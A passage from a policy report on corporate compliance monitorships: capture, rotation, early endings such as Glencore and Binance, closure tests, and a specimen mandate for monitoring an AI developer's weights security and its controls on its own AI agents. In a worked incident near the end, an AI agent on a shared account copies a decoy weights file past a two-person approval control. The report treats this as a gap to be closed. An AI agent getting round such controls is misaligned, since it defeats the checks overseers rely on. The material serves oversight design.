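| Serious failure, such as missed audits, a hidden conflict of interest, a leak or repeated failures in back-checks | The agency | Written reasons, and a chance for the monitor to answer |
| Complaint by the company | The agency | Unwelcome findings and spending within the approved budget are not grounds for removal |
| Resignation | The monitor | 60 days' notice, and a private interview with the agency |
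| Removal for any other reason | The head of the agency | Published reasons, and notice to the agency's inspector general |

When a monitor resigns or cannot continue, standard Justice Department terms let the company propose a new list of candidates. A company that has pushed a strict monitor into resigning therefore gets a second chance to write the shortlist. The agency should choose the replacement the same way it chose the original monitor, without a company shortlist. A deputy whom the agency has already approved can take over in the meantime, and the outgoing monitor should give the agency the register of findings before leaving.

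### Early endings in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 the Justice Department paused its monitorships while it considered ending some of them. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* (2025) reported that companies and their monitors met separately with senior officials, and that each side could argue for or against continuing. Officials also asked the monitors about their work and budgets. *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say* (Prentice and Lynch, 2025) cited one source as saying that companies had been pressing the department to remove their monitors.

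The commodities group Glencore, which had pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation in 2022, was the first to benefit. It paid $142 million for two monitors in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice told a federal court in Connecticut that it was using its "sole discretion" to end one of the monitorships that day (*Government's Notice Concerning Defendant's Monitor*, 2025). The notice refers to "the facts and circumstances" but gives no specific reason. Glencore said the department had recognised its progress on compliance.

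Nicodemus, the editor of Compliance Week, wrote that both monitorships ended more than a year early, whereas Radical Compliance's *DOJ Monitorship Policy Disappears* put the difference at about a month. How early they ended probably depends on whether the three years ran from the settlement or from the monitors' appointment.

The department kept some monitors in place, including the one at TD Bank, which had pleaded guilty to money laundering offences. iTiger's *Binance Nears Agreement to Exit US Justice Department Compliance Oversight* reported that the department extended the monitorship of the housing company Balfour Beatty Communities from September 2025 to June 2026 to allow more testing.

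Ending a monitorship early is reasonable in principle. If a company has fixed its problems, the monitor is a needless expense, and the chance of early release gives managers a reason to finish the work. But the public needs a way to tell a company that has improved from one that has lobbied well. In February 2026 Law360's *Compliance Group Of The Year* honoured the law firm WilmerHale partly for helping Glencore and NatWest Markets, a unit of the British bank NatWest, to end their monitorships. Law360 also honoured Sidley Austin, whose lawyers had persuaded the department to drop a monitor from a settlement involving the Navy and Coast Guard.

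Binance's case shows the risk that a company's political ties could influence a decision to end its monitorship. Bloomberg's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company was negotiating with prosecutors to drop its Justice Department monitor. CryptoRank wrote that the department would probably demand stricter compliance reporting first. Binance had also reportedly written the basic code for a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a Trump family business. Nothing public shows that this affected the talks.

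In early 2026, newspapers reported that Binance had dismissed internal investigators who found that more than $1 billion had flowed through the exchange to Iran-linked accounts. Binance said the dismissals were unrelated to those findings. Weiss (2026) reports in *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors* that both monitors stayed silent. In a letter to the Justice Department, Blumenthal (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's investigations subcommittee, asked whether Binance had obstructed its monitor, whether the monitor had reported misconduct, and whether officials had discussed ending the monitorship early.

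The Treasury then asked Binance for records and staff interviews, and by October 2026 the Justice Department was reviewing whether the company had broken its 2023 settlement, as The Straits Times' *US Justice Department scrutinises Binance compliance with 2023 settlement deal* reported. The department has not accused Binance of a breach. But if it had ended the monitorship in 2025, it would have lost an independent source of evidence shortly before it needed one. The Treasury's separate five-year monitorship was a useful safeguard because no single office could end both.

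### Lobbying as a route to capture

If a company can get a monitorship cut short by lobbying, it regains influence over the monitor's pay, which the mandate was meant to prevent. In the earlier example, escrow and a ban on other work eliminated the monitor's gain from concealment. But if a critical report raises the chance of an early end by 50 percentage points, because it spurs the company to lobby harder, reporting costs the monitor an average of $6 million of the remaining $12 million fee. A monitor who cares only about money and would lose $100 million if exposed then conceals the violation when the chance of detection is below 6%.

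The monitor may also know what officials want to hear. In 2025 monitors had to defend their work to a department whose leaders were sceptical of monitorships. Some might have played down problems to seem cooperative, while others had a reason to exaggerate them, since a company that still needed help would keep paying. Neither the company nor the monitor is neutral about whether problems remain, so the agency should rely on independent back-checks.

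Several terms make lobbying less useful:

- The settlement sets the tests for an early end and the first date on which the company may apply.
- The company applies in writing, and the agency publishes the application, apart from any secrets.
- Officials record every meeting and call about the monitorship, including those with politicians.
- If the monitorship ends early, the escrow account still pays the monitor's fixed fee for six months, during which the monitor writes a final report.
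- The suspended penalties stay in force until the original end date.

Continuing the fee does not remove all of the pressure, and the company will object to paying for work it no longer receives, but a candid last report is well worth six months' pay.

### What auditors and bank examiners do

Financial auditors and bank examiners, like monitors, can grow too close to a company, and both work under rules that limit how long they may stay.

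| Role | Leaves after | Cooling-off period before working for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner on a US listed company's audit | Five years | One year, for top management and accounting posts |
| Lead partner on an EU listed company's audit | Seven years | Two years, for key management posts |
| Examiner in charge of a large US national bank | About five years | One year |
| Monitor under the Justice Department's 2025 criminal memo | End of the monitorship | Two years |
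| ZTE's coordinator | End of the ten-year probation | Five years |

American rules let an audit firm stay with the same company indefinitely. The EU generally requires the firm to leave after ten years, though member states may allow longer if the company puts the audit out to tender.

Evidence from auditing suggests that changing the firm may not help. The accounting researchers Carcello and Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an auditor's first three years with a company, perhaps because a new firm does not yet know where to look. They found no increase after many years. However, the study did not test compulsory rotation, and companies that change auditors voluntarily may do so because they have something to hide.

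Changing the people looks more promising. In a 2014 study of Chinese companies, Lennox, Wu and Zhang found that auditors made more corrections to the accounts in a departing partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The new partner sees the accounts afresh, and the old one knows that the successor will soon read the files. In terms of the earlier model, a successor raises the chance of detection.

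Evidence from supply-chain audits also supports rotation, since auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. But rotation is not enough on its own. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and auditors there still falsified readings.

The best evidence on rotating bank examiners compares agencies rather than individuals. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining some American banks on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues reported in 2014 that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. Alternating the two showed which was more lenient, but it does not prove that rotation makes either stricter.

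In 2004, Congress passed the one-year ban on bank examiners joining banks they had overseen, after a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington. The bank's chief federal examiner had advised against formal action over its weak controls on money laundering, then took a job there in 2002. He had been in charge for only about four years, so a five-year limit on service would not have prevented this.

Research on such job moves is mixed. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that credit analysts gave more generous ratings to companies that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues found that government securities lawyers who later joined defence firms had generally pursued tougher cases, perhaps to show their skill. The findings may differ because the analysts joined companies they had rated, while the lawyers joined firms that sell expertise. A cooling-off period should therefore be strict for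 jobs at the monitored company and its close affiliates, and looser for jobs elsewhere in the industry. A wide ban would also drive away the few engineers who can do this work.

### Replacing the team in stages

For any monitorship longer than three years, the agency should replace the team gradually. The EU already requires audit firms to rotate their senior staff in phases instead of all at once. A monitor's team of nine could work like this:

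1. Nobody leaves in the first two years, except for cause.
2. From the third year, three people leave each year and three join. Each pair overlaps for a month.
3. The lead monitor leaves after four years at most, in a different year from the deputy.
4. Each newcomer retests some of the predecessor's cleared items before reading the predecessor's notes on them.
5. The agency, not the monitor's firm, approves every newcomer.

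Replacing team members loses some expertise, but the loss is bearable. If a newcomer works at half speed for the first six months, each replacement loses a quarter of a person-year. Replacing three of the nine people each year would lose three-quarters of a person-year, or about 8% of the team's annual capacity. Replacing all nine every three years would lose the same amount on average, but the whole team would be at half speed for six months, and a company with something to hide would know when that period was.

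The 8% does not include every drawback of rotation. Security clearances can take months, and each newcomer is one more person who knows the company's secrets. If only two people in the country understand a particular encryption system, the agency may have to keep one of them and test that person's work more often instead. Staggered rotation also does not affect the firm's own income, so the agency should decide every four years whether to reappoint the firm.

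### Signs of capture

No single sign proves capture, and most signs have an innocent explanation. The agency should look for them in records the monitor already keeps, such as the logs of requests and comments.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No adverse findings for two quarters | The company has improved | Retest a sample of the items that the monitor cleared |
| Document requests fall by half | The monitor now has direct access to the systems | Compare the access logs with the work plan |
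| The monitor interviews only managers | The work plan covers management this quarter | Ask junior staff whether anyone from the team has spoken to them |
| Drafts become milder after the company comments | The company corrected mistakes | Read the comments and look for the evidence behind each change |
| A team member talks to the company about a job, or joins it | The person wants to leave monitoring | Retest that person's work from the past year |
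| The company quotes the monitor's praise to customers | The praise is accurate | Ask who approved the quotation |
| Back-checks find violations that the monitor missed | Honest error | See whether the errors all favour the company |

The first sign is the hardest to interpret. Suppose 1% of a company's transactions used to be unlawful and the monitor tests 300 at random each quarter. If nothing has changed, the chance of finding no violations in two quarters is 0.99^600, or about 0.2%. So either the company has improved or the monitor has started missing violations, and only a test by someone else can show which.

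One sign should prompt questions within a month. Two signs at once, or any undisclosed job talks, should lead to a formal review by officials who did not choose the monitor. The agency should tell the monitor about the review soon after it starts, because an honest monitor can often explain the pattern quickly. If the agency clears the monitor, it should say so in writing, or the company will use the suspicion to resist later findings.

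### When to close a monitorship

Completing every required reform does not guarantee lasting compliance. In September 2026 a judge ended federal oversight of the police in Oakland, California, after 23 years. The department had met all 51 required reforms for the first time that May, but months later its monitor found that it had again fallen below the standard for finishing serious misconduct investigations on time, according to the Associated Press' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland Police Department after 23 years*. Some civil rights groups asked for at least one more year of oversight, but the plaintiffs' lawyers did not oppose ending it. One of those lawyers told the court that the department had slipped back every time it came close to compliance, according to CBS News' *Judge ends federal monitoring of Oakland Police Department*.

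A police force is a public body with elected overseers, so the judge could hand the job to someone else. A company under export or security rules often has nobody comparable. Before closing its monitorship, the agency should apply these tests:

- The company has repaired every serious fault, and the monitor has repeated the original tests.
- The company has met the standard for 12 months in a row, including at least one audit led by someone new to the team.
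- Back-checkers hired by the agency have tested 300 random transactions and found no violation, which makes an error rate above 1% unlikely. They have also tested nearly all of the most sensitive ones.
- For security rules, a new team of attackers has failed to reach a decoy, and the company noticed the attempt in time.
- The company's own staff found and reported most of the past year's violations before the monitor did.
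- The compliance department has a budget for the next two years and a head who can reach the board directly.
- The company has passed a trial absence. The monitor leaves the site for three months, keeps access to the logs and the employees' hotline, and then returns without notice to test what happened.

The trial absence responds to the main finding of Gallo and colleagues, that violations fall while the monitor is there. The company could misbehave during those months, and managers may guess that the absence is a test. But it is safer to learn how the company behaves without a monitor while the agency can still send the monitor back.

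If the company fails a test, the agency extends the monitorship by up to a year and states which test the company failed. If the company passes them all, the agency publishes its reasons and closes the monitorship, even if the monitor wants to stay. Back-checkers return unannounced after six months and after 18 months, at the company's expense. The agency keeps part of the escrow until the second visit. After a serious violation, it appoints a different monitor.

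## A worked design for an AI developer

A monitor appointed under a settlement leaves once the company has reformed. Governments and companies are now designing oversight of AI developers that would last as long as a developer builds powerful models. Because this oversight doesn't arise from a settlement, its terms have to come from a statute, a contract or a promise.

### A pledge, a bill, a law and a proposal

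On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord fits on one page (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company promises to control what its models do, appoint an internal team to check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord has no legal weight (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*), though Trump called it "morally binding".

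On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are to audit against are in place. The companies' four commitments do not include telling the government what an auditor finds.

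The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, would make outside checks compulsory. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations. A developer that over the past three years had total revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI would have to hire one to assess continuously whether it keeps catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Developers with at least $1 billion of such spending and revenue above $50 million would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own published safety rules.

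California's existing law, SB 813, does not require any developer to undergo a check. The state will designate expert verifiers whom developers may hire, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. If someone later sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given certified developers a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register from 2029. It also bars people from auditing anything they were responsible for at the company within the past 12 months.

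Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026) brought forward the deadlines in both laws and asked officials to study whether the largest developers should have to admit verifiers on site. The resulting report, in November, recommended compulsory checks through all stages of training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not law. The legislature returns on 7 December (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

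On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published five principles for federal legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists risk assessments that also cover internal use, mandatory testing, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model helps build its successors, and a rule tying the pace of development to progress on safeguards. The government could block training or release. Testers would also try to get at the model weights, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed. The FRONTIER Act would instead bar states from adding their own duties on audits and verification, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

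| Instrument | Status | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | Who receives the findings | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Pledge | Company | Not stated | Not stated | Committee of the company's board | Not stated |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Company, from verifiers that Commerce licenses | Company | Unredacted records, staff and systems, on request | Commerce and the company together, at least every six months | Ongoing, with no rotation |
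| SB 813 | Law, voluntary for developers | Company, from verifiers that the state designates | Company | Left to the parties | Company, while the state gets a yearly report on the verifier's methods and funding | Left to the parties |
| Order N-9-26 | Order to state officials | Undecided | Undecided | Asked about on-site verifiers | Undecided | Asked about periodic audits |
| California's November report | Recommendation | Company, or possibly the state | Company, with a surcharge | "Sufficient" access to models | State regulators, unredacted | Ongoing |
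| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Not stated, and agencies may test directly | Not stated | Like an employee's | Evaluators, regulators or both see sensitive material, and the public learns of serious incidents | Not stated |

Only the California report raises the possibility of the government assigning the monitor. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state should "consider" having officials assign evaluations to auditors. If agencies did the testing themselves, as Amodei's principles allow, there would be no private monitor to choose.

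### What a licence changes

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these texts, and its effect on a verifier's incentives is mixed. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had passed turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless an injured person can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a careless verifier could lose future work but would not have to compensate victims.

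The developer would still hire the verifier and could presumably hire another one later. Fathom praises the bill for licensing competing organizations, but those organizations' customers would be the companies they check, as in Gujarat. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblywoman behind California's auditor registry, has pointed to the same conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Even METR, which takes no fees from developers, faces some of this pressure. Its staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them.

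The bill deals with final reports better than with drafts. Commerce and the developer would receive each report simultaneously, and the verifier would have to describe any limits on its access. But the bill would not stop the developer from seeing an earlier draft alone, which is how Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi got a warning removed. Commerce could order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but the bill does not set how often or require a different organization to do it.

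### Objections

A shortage of qualified people is the most practical objection. If each of the accord's six companies had a team of 30, they would need 180 people, more than three times METR's entire staff. Not all of them would need to be specialists in AI behaviour, since a good security engineer can check who can open a weights file. If each team had eight AI specialists, the six teams would need 48. That is still about as many people as METR employs, so a government would have to start with security and export checks and add tests of the models later. The FRONTIER Act allows for some delay, since its verification duty would begin a year after Commerce licenses the first organization with spare capacity.

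Hiring does not fix weak tests. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results meaningful outside the test setting. Anka Reuel of Stanford said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. This part of the objection stands, because nobody can certify that a model will behave well as confidently as a monitor can already establish that an engineer copied a file.

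Compulsory checks may favour large companies. A 30-person team that costs $15 million a year would take about 0.02% of the revenue of a developer earning $68 billion a year, but 0.9% at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $5 billion over three years. A fund that charges every developer the same percentage removes that disadvantage. AI development spending, which the bill already defines, would be a fairer basis for the charge than revenue, because Google earns most of its money from advertising.

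Large companies could also benefit if a favourable audit shielded them in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. California was right to drop the presumption of reasonable care, and a federal law should not restore it. Amodei's principles would leave developers' liability intact even when they comply.

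Hot Air makes this argument more pointedly, claiming that the outside evaluators are connected to Anthropic through funders, friends and the effective altruism movement. Its article is hostile and assumes that such ties decide the results. Still, a developer's rivals have a fair interest in knowing who funds the people who will read their secrets. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to report their funding, and the candidate questions listed earlier would also reveal personal ties.

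Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, prefers review by the government itself. Government examiners, like those who inspect banks, would have stronger legal powers and no clients to please, but they would be hard to recruit. The specimen below assumes $500,000 a person, far above normal federal pay, and BIS has struggled even to close its existing checks on exports. A permanent inspectorate would be better than any private monitor if Congress funded it well enough to compete for engineers. Until then, the government can keep the jobs that matter most to the monitor's independence, which are assigning it, paying it and hiring the people who repeat its tests.

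Giving officials those jobs makes political misuse easier. Ross rejected Lichtenbaum as ZTE's monitor over a letter about Trump, and AI evaluation is already politically charged. Eastland reported that Trump officials had been suspicious of the best-qualified groups because of their ideological leanings, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences, and applicants would have to prove their "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". A hostile official could stretch that phrase to exclude almost anyone who has worked with a developer.

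A lottery does not help if that official has already decided who may enter the draw. Published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to a court would make the pool harder to manipulate. State attorneys general could also receive the reports, as the bill allows, so that one administration could not suppress them. The remaining risk is the strongest argument for keeping a second, state-level system of verification.

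Some critics reject the whole approach. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A monitor cannot settle that dispute because it can only check compliance with the limits lawmakers choose.

### The specimen mandate

The design covers one invented company with annual revenue of $68 billion. It needs a new statute, similar to the FRONTIER Act except that Commerce assigns and pays the monitor. Congress may not pass one soon, because Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate after the November elections, and overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. California could use the same terms if its legislature adopts the November recommendations.

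| Item | Yearly cost | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 30 staff at $500,000 each, including overheads | $15 million | Both numbers are assumptions |
| Computing for ten large investigations at $400,000 each | $4 million | The number of investigations is an assumption, and the unit cost is that of METR's inquiry at OpenAI |
| Back-checks of 200 findings out of 1,000, at three working days each | $1.4 million | All assumptions, using the same cost per person |
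| Total | $20.4 million | About 0.03% of the assumed revenue |

The staff alone cost about 0.02% of revenue. A team of 30 is five times the size of METR's group at Anthropic and somewhat smaller than HCSEC was in 2019. It would include 12 security engineers, eight specialists in testing AI models, six people for export rules and records, and four lawyers and investigators, one of whom would lead the team. This split is also an assumption, and Commerce should revise it after the first year.

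The budget should cover computing, because evaluators otherwise depend on the company for it. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, which it used on a model from the same family as the attacking model. The fund should buy computing at the normal price instead. For the most sensitive analysis, the monitor can use its own machines to run an openly available model, which is less capable but does not come from the company under review.

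The mandate has eight clauses.

1. **Scope.** The monitor tests the security of model weights, compliance with export rules on who may use the models, and whether the company's controls on its own AI agents work. The company designs those controls, and the monitor does not advise on them.
2. **Selection.** Commerce licenses firms against published criteria. It draws one by lot from those that have the skills and the capacity and no conflict of interest. The company has ten working days to object in writing, and Commerce publishes the result with its reasons.
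3. **Payment.** Every very large developer pays the same percentage of its AI development spending into a common fund, which Commerce sets for three years at a time. The fund pays the monitor. The monitor's firm does no other business with any developer that pays into the fund.
4. **Access.** The monitor has desks, read-only accounts and a live copy of the logs that record every transfer of weights. It can interview staff in private. The company keeps a list of approved locations for weights and updates it before any new copy exists.
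5. **Back-checks.** Engineers hired by Commerce repeat a random fifth of the monitor's findings, including the items that it cleared, and every finding about copies of weights.
6. **Reports.** Commerce and the company receive all drafts and final reports in the same message, every quarter. The monitor reports any copy of weights outside the approved list within 24 hours, and writes a public summary every six months.
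7. **Rotation.** Nobody leaves in the first two years except for cause. From the third year, ten of the 30 leave and ten join each year, and the lead monitor serves at most four years. Commerce then decides whether to keep the firm or draw another.
8. **Repair.** The company meets fixed deadlines for each kind of fault. Lateness costs $1 million a day, which is the maximum daily penalty for a breach of the FRONTIER Act's verification rules.

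Newcomers working at half speed for their first six months, as assumed earlier, cost $1.25 million of the payroll each year. Commerce fixes the fund's percentage for three years because companies will lobby over it.

The idea of a shared inspection fund is old. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the inspection bodies known as TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite it as a model for AI in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Boiler owners ran that association, whereas the specimen design leaves the fund with the government. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body could run the lottery and the fund if Congress did not want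 to give both to Commerce.

### A copied file

Suppose that at 21:40 on a Tuesday an engineer copies a complete one-terabyte set of weights from an approved server to a workstation in the same building. The engineer wants to finish an experiment and has no plan to steal anything, but the workstation is not on the approved list and is connected to the internet.

The transfer takes a little over two hours and sets off an alarm. The company's night staff see that the engineer has permission to read the file, so they close the alarm. The monitor also receives the log entry. On Wednesday morning an analyst compares the night's transfers with the approved list, notices the workstation, and asks for the copied file's hash. The hash matches that of the company's newest model.

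By noon the monitor has credible evidence, and the 24 hours begin. The night staff have already dismissed the alarm, so somebody might wipe the workstation to hide the mistake. The monitor therefore tells Commerce at 13:00, and at 13:30 asks a named security executive to disconnect and seal the machine. Investigators then find that six hours of its network log are missing, long enough for a fast connection to have sent the file out twice.

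The company might not have had to report this under existing or proposed law. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or injury, and gives the developer 15 days to report. The FRONTIER Act does not require injury and sets a 72-hour deadline, but the clock starts only when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. The company's lawyers could argue that the access was authorised, because the engineer had permission to open the file, and that nothing left the building. The mandate avoids this argument by covering any copy in an unapproved place.

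The dispute begins when the company and Commerce receive the draft report. The company asks the monitor to replace "unauthorised copy" with "misplaced file" and to state that no weights left the company. It also points out that the draft gives the wrong time for the first alarm. The monitor corrects the time and keeps its description of the copy. On whether weights left the company, it writes that it found no sign of a further transfer but cannot rule one out for the missing six hours. Commerce can read the company's request, the monitor's answer and both versions of the report. The company may discipline the engineer, but it first sends its reasons to Commerce because the engineer has spoken to the monitor.

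The underlying fault is that a single insider could copy the weights, so the company has three days to stop the immediate danger and 30 to complete the repair. On the second day it withdraws the permission. On day 28 it announces a system that requires two people to approve each copy. The next day the monitor repeats the test with a decoy file. The system blocks an engineer, but an AI agent using a shared account copies the file without approval. The company closes that gap, and the monitor confirms the repair on day 41. Being 11 days late costs the company $11 million.

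Commerce's own engineers then repeat the test and search the past year's logs. On an unapproved machine, they find one earlier copy that the monitor's analyst had cleared by mistake. Commerce has someone else redo that analyst's work for the period. The next public summary gives the number of days the repair was overdue and describes what went wrong, since the fault has now been fixed.

| Step | White House accord | FRONTIER Act | Specimen mandate |
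|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the copy | The auditor sees the log if its contract allows | The verifier can demand the log | The monitor already reads the log |
| Telling the government | Nobody has to | The company within 72 hours, if it accepts that the access was unauthorised | The monitor within 24 hours |
| Arguing over the report | The company can see drafts first and change auditors later | Both sides get the final report together, but the company can see drafts first and change verifiers later | Both sides get every draft, and the company cannot change the monitor |
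| Repairing the fault | The board committee sees to it, with no deadline | The company must describe its plan within days, but late repairs carry no specific penalty | Fixed deadlines, a repeated test and a daily charge |

A company with a careful board would probably handle this incident well under the accord. The auditor would tell the board committee, the committee would order a repair, and the company would have good commercial reasons to hurry because its weights are among its most valuable property. The accord fails if the committee decides to keep quiet about the missing six hours, perhaps because a share sale or a new model is a week away. By then the auditor has done everything the accord requires. It can resign, but its contract may forbid it to explain why, and the company can hire a replacement. Under the mandate, Commerce would have known about the missing hours since one o'clock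 on Wednesday.
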